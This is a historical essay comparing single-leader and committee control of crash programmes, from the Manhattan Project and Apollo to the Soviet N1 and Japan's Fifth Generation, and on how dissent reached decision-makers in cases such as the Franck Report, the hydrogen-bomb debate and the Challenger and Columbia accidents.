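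The formula does not hold if the routes can all fail for the same reason. If there is an even chance of an obstacle that would block every route, each route must work 60 percent of the time when the obstacle is absent to keep its overall chance at 30 percent. The chance that at least one of four routes succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49 percent, and adding routes cannot raise that above 50 percent.

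Groves faced an obstacle of this kind when he asked the Chicago scientists how much material a bomb would need and they told him their estimate was good to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. If the true figure had been at the high end, all four factories would have been too small. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated.

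The formula can also understate the value of parallel routes, since two that fail separately may work together. Lenfle thinks earlier writers missed this. They treated the project as a race in which the manager waits and then backs the winner. Groves's people did the same until 1944. They dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 and raced the remaining methods against one another, but by spring 1944 none of the uranium methods could enrich enough material to the level a bomb needed.

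The solution came from a method that the Uranium Committee had considered in 1940 and decided not to pursue. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was enriching uranium slightly by heating one wall of a tall double pipe and cooling the other. Roosevelt had since ordered that the Navy stay out of the bomb project, so Groves lost track of Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it. Groves saw its value at once and gave a contractor ninety days to build a much larger copy. In 1945 Abelson's process fed the diffusion plant, which in turn fed the magnets. The committee had been wrong to reject the method, and secrecy in the chain of command had then kept Groves from following its progress.

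The plutonium bomb also ran into a crisis that summer. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium at another down a gun barrel, but samples from the first reactors underwent spontaneous fission at five times the expected rate, so the bomb would fizzle before the pieces met. Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on a more difficult design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium inwards. He reorganised the whole laboratory around it in two weeks, but for another month he made sure that people could return to the gun design if the measurements proved wrong. The implosion bomb worked in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

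Lenfle concludes that parallel work needs somebody who can see all the routes, stop one, combine two, or move people between them, and that Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few who could. The argument is persuasive for 1944, when waiting for several laboratories to agree would have wasted months, but it rests on one project that everyone knows succeeded. The leaders' control also coexisted with a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where the scientific staff heard about one another's work, which made the laboratory much more open internally than the project around it. Groves accepted the meeting mainly to keep up morale.

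Haste led to setbacks. The Military Policy Committee, on the advice of Groves and Conant, skipped the small trial factories that engineers normally build first. In December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first set of magnets in Tennessee because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted the coils, and the first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late. His mandate was also hard to end. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although some of the project's scientists now opposed dropping the weapon on a city.

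### The British committee

Committees can work quickly, as one did in Britain. In spring 1940, after the refugee physicists Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch had calculated that a fairly small lump of uranium-235 would explode, the British government set up a group of scientists under the code name MAUD. About fifteen months later, the group delivered its report on the use of uranium for a bomb (M.A.U.D. Committee, 1941). The members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they now thought the bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war.

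The *MAUD Committee Report*, reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gave specific estimates where the American reviews had been vague. It estimated that about 25 pounds of material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a factory able to supply three bombs a month would cost around £5 million, and that enough material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Bush and Conant saw a draft in July 1941, days after the second disappointing American review. The Department of Energy's history treats the report as the turning point for the American programme.

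Both countries had given the question to a committee, so the use of a committee can't explain why Britain moved quickly and the United States slowly. The British started with a better calculation. They also asked a more specific question, whether a bomb could affect the war, while the Americans had put most of their effort into uranium as a source of power. Briggs made things worse by locking the British reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee, as Mark Oliphant, one of the MAUD physicists, found when he visited the United States in the summer of 1941.

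The MAUD scientists were right that a bomb was possible but badly wrong about how to make one. They recommended only gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, magnetic separation, the centrifuge and thermal diffusion, the method Abelson used. The American gaseous diffusion plant did not start producing until January 1945, and then only as one stage in the chain. If the Americans had followed the committee's advice on method as well as on feasibility, they would almost certainly not have had a bomb in the summer of 1945. Britain could not have afforded to try every route, and from 1943 many of its scientists joined the American project. The committee answered the physics question very well on a small budget, but building a bomb took an industrial country's money and someone to direct the spending.

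### Webb, Wiesner and the way to the Moon

In May 1961, President John Kennedy set NASA the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out. He left open how to get there. One rocket could fly straight to the surface and back, but it would have to be enormous. NASA could also launch the ship in parts and join or refuel them in Earth orbit. The third method, lunar-orbit rendezvous, was to leave the main ship circling the Moon while a small lander went down and came back to it. This saved a great deal of weight because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home never had to land. But according to NASA's account of the choice, a failed rendezvous would strand the astronauts with no hope of rescue.

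John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, championed the third method, lunar-orbit rendezvous, in two 1961 letters to Robert Seamans, one of Webb's deputies. NASA's *Enchanted Rendezvous* reprints both. In early 1962 the head of manned spaceflight, Brainerd Holmes, asked his deputy Joseph Shea to compare the options. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history reproduced on Apollo Explorer, Holmes also wanted to get the rocket builders in Huntsville and the spacecraft engineers in Houston working together. Wernher von Braun, who ran Huntsville, had favoured joining ships in Earth orbit. He came round in June, and NASA announced its choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous on 11 July 1962, nobody having imposed a decision up to that point.

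The opposition came from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. A panel of his advisory committee thought NASA had overrated lunar rendezvous and eventually preferred flying two men directly to the Moon's surface. Wiesner had also hired Nicholas Golovin, a former NASA official, who in early July found a table in NASA's papers that gave lunar rendezvous the highest chance of disaster. Shea answered that the table contained an error and that the risks of all three methods were about the same. He did not persuade them, and Webb had to agree that the choice made in July was only tentative.

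The argument ran for four months. In August Webb told Wiesner that he valued independent judgement but could not make an operating agency's decisions subject to it. In September Wiesner contradicted von Braun in front of reporters while Kennedy was touring Huntsville, and the president had to break up the quarrel. NASA commissioned studies from two contractors, who found the alternatives feasible but less likely to succeed and slower to reach a first landing. NASA estimated that switching would cause a ten-month delay and might add $3 billion to the cost.

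On 24 October Webb ended the dispute with a letter in which he wrote that he would award the lander contract unless Wiesner's objections were serious enough to take to the White House. This left it to Wiesner to raise the matter with Kennedy, who was in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis. Wiesner let it drop, and NASA named the manufacturer in early November. The historians at Apollo Explorer think Kennedy would almost certainly have backed Webb, whose job was to run the agency.

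Every Apollo crew that landed got back to the main ship safely, which shows that the method worked but not that the others would have failed. Wiesner had never called it impossible. His panel could demand reasons, and it forced NASA to recheck its calculations and defend its choice in public, but it could not delay the programme past the date on which Webb wanted to sign a contract. That division of labour is reasonable for a choice among workable options, when a wrong choice would mean delay and expense, but it would be a poor one if only the adviser had noticed a fatal flaw.

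### Testing the whole rocket at once

George Mueller replaced Holmes in September 1963. The existing plan was to fly the Saturn V first with only its bottom stage working, then with two stages, then with three. Given the time left and a shrinking budget, Mueller decided that this would miss Kennedy's deadline. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told the field centres that the first flight would have all three stages working and carry a complete spacecraft. He also wanted astronauts on the third flight rather than the seventh, and he gave the centres less than two weeks to reply.

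One manager at Huntsville described the reaction there as "shock and incredulity". Von Braun's team had seen many of its early rockets blow up, and had learned to change one thing at a time. Some of its members went over Mueller's head. In Air & Space's *A&S Interview*, Mueller recalls that Seamans heard them out and then told them, "You better talk to George about it." Von Braun also doubted the plan but endorsed it. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody could quantify the odds for a rocket that had never flown.

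The first complete Saturn V flew almost perfectly on 9 November 1967. Testing the stages separately would have meant four flights and about another year of preparation. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise, two engines on the second stage shut down early, and the third stage would not restart. Engineers traced the engine failures to a fuel line that broke only in a vacuum. In ground tests the cold line had turned the air around it to liquid, which damped its vibration. They redesigned the line, and in December 1968 the third Saturn V carried three men around the Moon.

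The approval rules that Sah and Stiglitz studied help explain why Mueller's decision alone was enough here. With no crew aboard, a failure would have lost a rocket and spacecraft worth about $180 million together, and perhaps some months. That loss would have been large but recoverable, and a rule requiring every centre to agree would have blocked the idea. Ground tests also reduced the risk, because NASA fired each complete stage on a test stand before it flew.

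### The rival designers

The Soviet programme took the same risk without first firing the complete first stage on the ground. The first stage of its Moon rocket, the N1, had thirty engines, and nobody ever built a stand to fire them all together. The designers expected to find the faults in flight. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, a fire at the base of the first stage shut down every engine after 70 seconds on the first launch, in February 1969. In July the second rocket fell back on its launch complex and exploded. Two more attempts failed, in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet leadership ended the project in 1974, and according to Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025), officials denied for years that it had existed.

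Nobody below the Party leadership could settle disputes among the Soviet chief designers, each of whom ran a design bureau and had his own patrons. Sergei Korolev, who had launched the first satellite and the first man in space, wanted to burn liquid oxygen and kerosene. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading maker of rocket engines, insisted on highly toxic propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures. Neither gave way, and Korolev turned to an aircraft-engine bureau with little experience of rockets. A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, was also competing for the Moon. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* describes how his feud with Korolev shaped the programme from the start. In August 1964 the leadership gave the landing to Korolev and a flight around the Moon to Chelomei. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) treats this split as part of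 a longer contest for official favour.

Webb also had powerful, strong-willed subordinates, and von Braun and the Houston engineers disagreed about as much as Korolev and Chelomei did. But NASA had an office with final authority to settle such disagreements. On this reading, the Soviet state ran its Moon programme with too little central control, despite its centralised politics.

There are reasons to be cautious about blaming the N1's failure on the rivalry between Korolev and Glushko. The August 1964 decision to go to the Moon came three years after Apollo began, as Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* points out, and the programme was short of money throughout. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, notes that journalists and participants kept returning to the clash between the two men, while shortages and technical limits had dogged the N1 from the beginning.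 The quarrel makes a better story than the missing test stand, which looks more like the result of haste and lack of money than of rivalry.

Another weakness is that a leader's authority may not pass to a successor. The Soviet landing programme's limited central direction came from Korolev's reputation and connections, and when he died in January 1966, Vasily Mishin inherited the bureau without them. NASA survived the departures of Holmes and, later, Webb because their authority belonged to their posts.

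### What the leader did not hear

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Engineers had filled their Apollo capsule with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the cabin held plenty of nylon netting and Velcro. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure sealed it. Because the rocket was unfuelled, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous.

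In December 1965 Samuel Phillips, the general who directed the Apollo programme under Mueller, had sent the capsule's maker, North American Aviation, a damning review of its workmanship and management. Webb seems to have learned of the review only when Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing after the fire. Webb had persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to let NASA investigate itself. The board NASA chose was frank about the failings, but the agency was still judging its own work.

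Single-leader control was only partly to blame for the fire. The chain of command put pressure on every level to keep to a date, and nobody had the job of saying that the date was unsafe. But outside review had not caught the danger either. The hazards that Wiesner pressed on Webb in 1962 were radiation and weightlessness. NASA flew no astronauts for the next twenty-one months while engineers rebuilt the capsule, and Congress created a safety panel outside the programme.

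### Admiral Rickover's reactor

Hyman Rickover set out to build a nuclear reactor that would fit in a submarine, and he succeeded. He was the officer in charge of nuclear propulsion, with posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear work after the war, so he could send a request from one office and approve it in the other. He backed two designs in parallel, as textbooks recommend, one cooled by ordinary water under pressure and the other by liquid sodium. The water-cooled *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955. The sodium reactor in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, leaked. Rickover chose the water-cooled design, and the Navy replaced the *Seawolf*'s reactor with one of that type.

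The water-cooled design that Rickover had chosen for the Navy then spread to civilian power. In 1953 the Commission assigned him to build the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and he used the technology he knew. The Navy's suppliers went on to sell similar plants to electricity companies, at first losing money on fixed-price contracts. In "Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in" (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this head start decided the market. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, came to dominate nuclear power worldwide, even though many experts had thought other types better suited to generating electricity.

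A technology can become locked in because plants get cheaper to build with experience. Suppose that each time the number of plants of one type doubles, the cost of building another falls by 10 percent. A light-water plant that started at 100 costs about 66 once sixteen exist. A rival type that starts at 80 would cost only about 52 after sixteen plants. But each electricity company sensibly chooses the familiar type at 66 over the first rival plant at 80, so the rival's cost never falls to 52 and companies keep building the type that is more expensive in the long run.

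Whether light water was the more expensive reactor is much less certain. Britain and France both built gas-cooled reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, but France abandoned its own for light water in 1969, and Britain's later ones suffered long delays. Canada's heavy-water reactors did better, and some remain in use. Cowan's claim depends on what the alternatives would have cost after decades of practice, which nobody can observe, just as nobody knows what ARPA-E's rejected proposals would have produced. Even if light water was not more expensive, there was still a serious problem, because Rickover was responsible for submarines and no one had the job of keeping other options open for the power stations that would follow.

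### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation computer project, a ten-year effort to build machines that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry set up an institute under Kazuhiro Fuchi, an engineer from one of its laboratories, and the big electronics companies lent him researchers. Fuchi was a determined leader and had a clear plan. The computers would run on formal logic, in programming languages built for the purpose, with many processors making deductions at the same time.

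The project alarmed Western governments, and the United States responded in 1983 with a military computing programme. By the time the Japanese project ended in 1992, it had cost around 54 billion yen, or some $400 million. It had built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly and trained a generation of researchers. Hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary microprocessors had improved so fast that cheap workstations could do much of the same work, and because the speed of deduction turned out not to be the hard part of artificial intelligence. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

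The institute had set n at 1 in the formula. It tried different hardware designs, but all of them assumed that logic programming was the way to build intelligent machines, so they failed for the same reason. The institute published freely, held international conferences and invited foreign researchers to visit, so secrecy was not the problem. Critics could see the work and comment on it, but none of them controlled any of the money, and the ministry kept to the same bet for a decade.

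### Do the famous successes mislead?

Most of what people believe about single leaders comes from projects they have heard of, which are mostly triumphs. Suppose, as an invented example, that of 100 programmes under single leaders, 10 triumph, 30 do moderately well and 60 fail. Of 100 under committees, 3 triumph, 72 do moderately well and 25 fail. Someone who reads only about the triumphs will find a single leader in 10 of the 13 and conclude that single leaders are the key to success, without learning about the 60 that failed.

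No one has a complete list of crash programmes, so the real numbers are unknown. Sah and Stiglitz gave a reason to expect this kind of pattern, since the quality of managers varies more when fewer people choose them. Missing cases are also easy to find. In 1942, the year Groves took command, the industrialist Howard Hughes began a giant wooden flying boat to carry troops across the Atlantic. Hughes controlled every detail. The aircraft flew only once, for about a mile, in November 1947, two years after the war ended.

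The second difficulty is that the successful leaders had advantages besides their authority. The programmes discussed so far line up like this:

| Programme | Could one person settle disputes? | Money | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US uranium work, 1939–41 | No | Very little | Unclear: power or a bomb | Slow progress |
| British MAUD Committee, 1940–41 | No | Enough for a study | Say whether a bomb was possible | Right answer in about 15 months |
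| US bomb project, 1942–45 | Yes, under a small committee | About $2.2 billion | A bomb for this war | Two working designs |
| Apollo, 1961–69 | Yes | Over 4 percent of the federal budget at its peak | A landing by 1970 | Landing in July 1969 |
| Soviet Moon landing, 1964–74 | Not in practice | Less, and later | A landing before the Americans | Four failed launches |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Yes, within the ministry's plan | About $400 million | "Intelligent" computers | Working machines, few users |

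The two great successes had money, a clear goal and a leader, so we can't tell from them which mattered most. The Fifth Generation had a leader and respectable funding, but its goal was so broad that nobody could say whether it had been reached. Money was not enough either. The United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered aircraft that was never built, while officials kept changing their minds about what it was for. The MAUD scientists succeeded with little money and no single leader because they had one question that could be answered.

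A better way to isolate the leader's part is to look at moments when only the leader changed. Groves's arrival was one, and Mueller's was another, since he had the same goal as Holmes and a tightening budget. Each man made a disputed decision within weeks that saved months, at some risk. But these are only two cases, both from programmes that succeeded, and a similar search among failed programmes might find new leaders whose fast decisions caused the failure.

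The leaders contributed much less to the ideas. A British committee provided the confidence that a bomb would work, and an American one chose the four routes. Abelson's process came from a service that the president had excluded. Houbolt, who worked outside the centres that would build the spacecraft, kept lunar rendezvous under consideration by writing to a senior official over his superiors' heads. Groves and Webb were good at acting on such proposals once they heard them, which for Groves was not until 1944.

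## How advice and dissent reach the person in charge

A leader with final authority still depends on other people to learn what is technically possible and what is about to go wrong. Groves lost track of Abelson's process until 1944, and Webb seems to have learned of the Phillips review from a senator. C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a physicist, gave the best-known account of this weakness in lectures at Harvard in 1960, published the next year as *Science and Government*. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported his worry that in advanced societies a handful of men secretly make decisions on which everyone's life depends. His main example was a quarrel between two scientists who advised the British government on air warfare.

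### Tizard's committee and Churchill's scientist

Henry Tizard, a chemist who ran Imperial College in London, chaired a small committee that the Air Ministry set up in the winter of 1934–35 to look for a defence against bombers. Its members soon heard of a proposal to detect aircraft by radio, and they backed it. This became radar, and Britain had a working chain of coastal stations when war began in 1939. Snow thought the committee succeeded because it had one clear goal, had close enough ties to the ministry to get things done, and could follow up its own recommendations.

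Tolerance of dissent had little to do with the success of Henry Tizard's air defence committee. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, joined the committee in 1935 and pressed for schemes other than radar, such as infrared detection and mines dropped in the path of aircraft. The following year Patrick Blackett and A. V. Hill resigned because they could not work with him, and the air minister reappointed the committee without Lindemann. The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961) describes him as "outnumbered and overruled". But when Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann went into government with him and Tizard lost most of his influence.

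Snow called this "court politics", meaning the pursuit of power through someone who already has a great deal of it. Lindemann wrote Churchill a stream of short minutes. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers, *LINDEMANN, Ferderick Alexander Vol2*, these often came with a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned.

On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a minute that used a few lines of arithmetic to estimate what bombing could do to Germany. German raids on British towns suggested that each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area drove 100 to 200 people from their homes. A heavy bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost, carrying three tons each time, so it would drop about 40 tons and make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their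 bombs landed on Germany's 58 largest towns, that would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless, and only 22 million lived there.

Wilkie, in *Massacre by miscalculation*, quotes Snow's account of the reaction to Cherwell's estimate. Tizard studied the statistics and concluded that the estimate was five times too high. Blackett, working separately, concluded that it was six times too high. The bombing went ahead, and a survey of the destruction after the war showed that the estimate had been ten times too high. The assumption that half the bombs would hit a town was an obvious weak point. The year before the estimate, Cherwell's own assistant had compared 633 photographs with bomber crews' reports. He found that only about one in three of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

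Snow's story gives the minute more influence than it had. The Air Ministry had issued its directive for bombing German towns in February. According to the Government of Canada's *Crucible of War, 1939-1945*, 234 aircraft attacked the old port of Lübeck under that directive on the night of 28 March, two days before Cherwell wrote. Cherwell's figures were also close to the air staff's own. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, found only slight differences between Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage needed and one by Arthur Tedder, a senior air force commander. That agreement is weak support for the estimates if both men worked from the same data on British bomb damage, but it does mean that the policy did not rest on one scientist's calculations.

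Tizard (1942), in *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*, told the air minister that he did not disagree with the bombing policy but thought it could succeed only on a much larger scale. In a minute to Cherwell the same day, he added that it could not be decisive before mid-1943. Cherwell (1942), in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, replied that even on Tizard's low figures an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany. One-fifth of Cherwell's forecast would still leave four to eight million people homeless. R. V. Jones, who had studied under Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell) and ran scientific intelligence for the air force, also objected that Snow had exaggerated Lindemann's hostility to radar.

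Tizard's objection therefore did reach a minister, in writing, within three weeks, but the minister had already made up his mind. Sinclair (1942), in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*, had told Churchill that he found Cherwell's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", provided that Britain could build enough bombers. Churchill had no second scientist at his side to check the sums. Snow's conclusion that a lone scientist among politicians is dangerous, whoever he is, still holds after the corrections, and it would have applied to Tizard too.

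### The Franck Report

In the spring of 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, set up an Interim Committee to advise him on atomic energy. Accounts differ on whether he asked for its advice on using the bomb. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, recalled in the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1989) that Stimson reserved that question for himself and General George Marshall. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the committee concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee also had a Scientific Panel of four project leaders: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In the museum's view, the panel was partly meant to calm scientists who were unhappy about having no say.

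Compton briefed his Chicago laboratory on 2 June, and seven of its scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply in nine days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) dealt mainly with what would happen after the war. It argued that physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, so other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. After that, only an international agreement could protect American cities, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. The scientists proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement looked hopeless, they preferred to delay even the demonstration, because the first explosion would start an arms race and each year of waiting would lengthen the American lead.

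The Chicago scientists were about right on the timing of a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, helped by spies. But the scientists knew little about the state of Japan, its secret diplomacy or the plans to invade it, and they wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy. Secrecy also kept their case from people who might have taken it up. The Army classified the report and numbered the copies, and a censor inked out a sentence.

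Franck took the report to Washington, where he heard that Stimson was out of town. Compton sent it on with a critical covering note, and historians do not know whether Stimson read it. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) gave the panel's answer on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They fairly reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and claimed no special competence in political or military questions. Franck's group had asked how to prevent an arms race, but the panel considered whether a demonstration would end the war, and wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely" to do so. OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, records that the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

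The panel's doubt was reasonable, since a demonstration bomb might have failed and Japan did not surrender immediately even after Hiroshima. A better route to Stimson might well have changed nothing. Still, Compton had briefed the seven signatories on the committee's conclusions, criticised their report in his covering note and then helped to judge it. Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then tried to reach Truman. In July he collected about 70 signatures on a petition and sent it through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to drop the bomb went out.

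### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 reopened the question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite heavy hydrogen. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed for a crash programme. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman had apparently not heard of the weapon until that October.

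The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission asked their General Advisory Committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort at once. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. Unlike Franck's group, they could see the secret technical work and question the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a State Department adviser and the Commission's own intelligence staff.

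The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", within five years. It warned that nobody could learn whether a design worked without exploding one. All eight members opposed an all-out effort. Six signed a statement that the bomb "should never be produced", arguing that America's large stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet Super about as effectively as another Super would. Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement that called the weapon evil "in any light" but tied American restraint to a pledge that other nations would be invited to join.

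The commissioners also disagreed. In Lilienthal's (1949) memorandum to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues advised against the bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret first and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. The memorandum named who held each view and enclosed the advisers' report, so by mid-November Truman had the objections in the objectors' own words.

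Truman asked three men to advise him on whether to build the hydrogen bomb. They were Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer and Conant but was not persuaded by them. Arneson, who worked on the question for Acheson, recalled that he, Acheson and two other officials never had to convince one another, because they all thought there was no choice. George Kennan, the department's leading expert on the Soviet Union and an opponent of the bomb, was not in the working group. The three men reported to Truman on 31 January 1950 in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

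Hardly anyone outside the government had been able to follow the argument over the hydrogen bomb. The advisers had asked Truman to declassify enough information for the public to understand how destructive the weapon would be. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the country only that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". In a letter in the *President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) also told Lilienthal to release no further official information without his approval.

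The advisers were right to doubt the design they examined, which did not work. The American bomb of November 1952 used a different idea, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the committee basically correct. But the new idea came out of the kind of intensive work that the committee had opposed. Its members had also thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The commissioners expected the Russians to need about as long as the Americans, and the Soviet test of a full two-stage weapon in 1955 supported their view.

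Truman received this advice and overruled it, whereas the scientists' advice in 1945 probably never reached him. The document that conveyed the advice so well later harmed Oppenheimer, the committee's chairman. At the 1954 hearing that ended his access to secrets, a government lawyer questioned him about its sentence saying that the bomb should never be produced, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows.

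### The night before Challenger

By the 1980s NASA had a formal procedure for approving a space shuttle launch. Contractors certified their own hardware, and the field centre in charge of that hardware reviewed it next, followed by the shuttle programme's managers in Houston and then headquarters in Washington. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this was a strict hierarchy, because every level could block a launch. But each level got most of its information from the level below.

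On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and cold made the rubber slow to spring back into place. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing. The engineers recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

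Managers at NASA's Marshall centre in Huntsville objected strongly to the advice. One said he was appalled, and another asked whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch. Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line. During the break, a senior executive told the company's head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and four managers reversed the advice without letting the people who had given it vote. The Marshall managers did not mention the dispute to the programme manager in Houston or to the official in Washington who had the final say. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

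The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry led by former secretary of state William Rogers, found that the people who made the decision to launch had not known about the written advice or the recent trouble with the seals. It thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. They showed the managers that seals had been damaged at 53°F, but seals had also been damaged at 75°F, so temperature looked like a poor explanation. The commission compared all the flights, including the undamaged ones, which nobody had done on the night. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in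 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the results.

A weak message can also be ineffective even when it reaches the person in charge. On the launch morning Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle itself, told the Houston programme manager directly that it was worried about ice on the launch tower, and he went ahead. The commission found the company's words too ambiguous to tell whether they were a recommendation against launching.

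An objection is less likely to reach the top with each level it must pass through, just as a proposal is less likely to succeed with each approval it needs. Suppose each level passes on a serious warning four times in five. A warning from a Thiokol engineer had to get past the company's managers, Marshall and Houston, and then be taken seriously in Washington, so it would get through 0.8⁴, or 41 percent of the time. If the engineer also had a direct line to the top and dared to use it half the time, and the two routes failed independently, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.59 × 0.5, or about 70 percent. Improving every level from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it slightly less, to 66 percent. But a direct line also carries mistaken warnings, and an administrator who receives twenty before every launch will soon start to skim them.

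### Columbia and the power to grant waivers

NASA created a safety office at headquarters after the *Challenger* accident. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Engineers studying the damage tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military cameras. The manager who chaired the mission's management team asked who required the pictures, found no formal requirement, and ended the effort. One engineer wrote an email protesting against the decision but did not send it. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and again all seven crew members died.

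The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the engineers had been required to prove that the wing was unsafe, although NASA's engineers normally had to prove that something was safe before it flew. Without pictures, they could not prove either. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a repair problem. They also had a deadline to finish the core of the space station by February 2004, and had handed out a screensaver that counted down the days.

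The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board wanted to take the power to relax a rule away from managers who were falling behind schedule because of it. The authority would be able to refuse a waiver, whereas an adviser such as Wiesner could only argue with Webb about the route to the Moon.

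One of the board's models was the naval reactor programme, which Admiral Rickover had dominated for three decades. Its leaders encouraged minority opinions and bad news. When nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine the case against it themselves. An organisation can evidently have both strong personal command and a working channel for dissent, though Rickover's programme had decades to develop the habit.

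### What open argument costs

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team and a Soviet spy, attended the weekly staff meetings that Groves had tolerated at Los Alamos. He passed on detailed plans of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. His confession in early 1950 also wrecked an agreement on sharing atomic information with Britain that, as Arneson remembered it, was nearly ready. Franck's group had argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. That is a reason not to rely on secrecy for long, but a year or two matters a great deal to a government trying to stay ahead.

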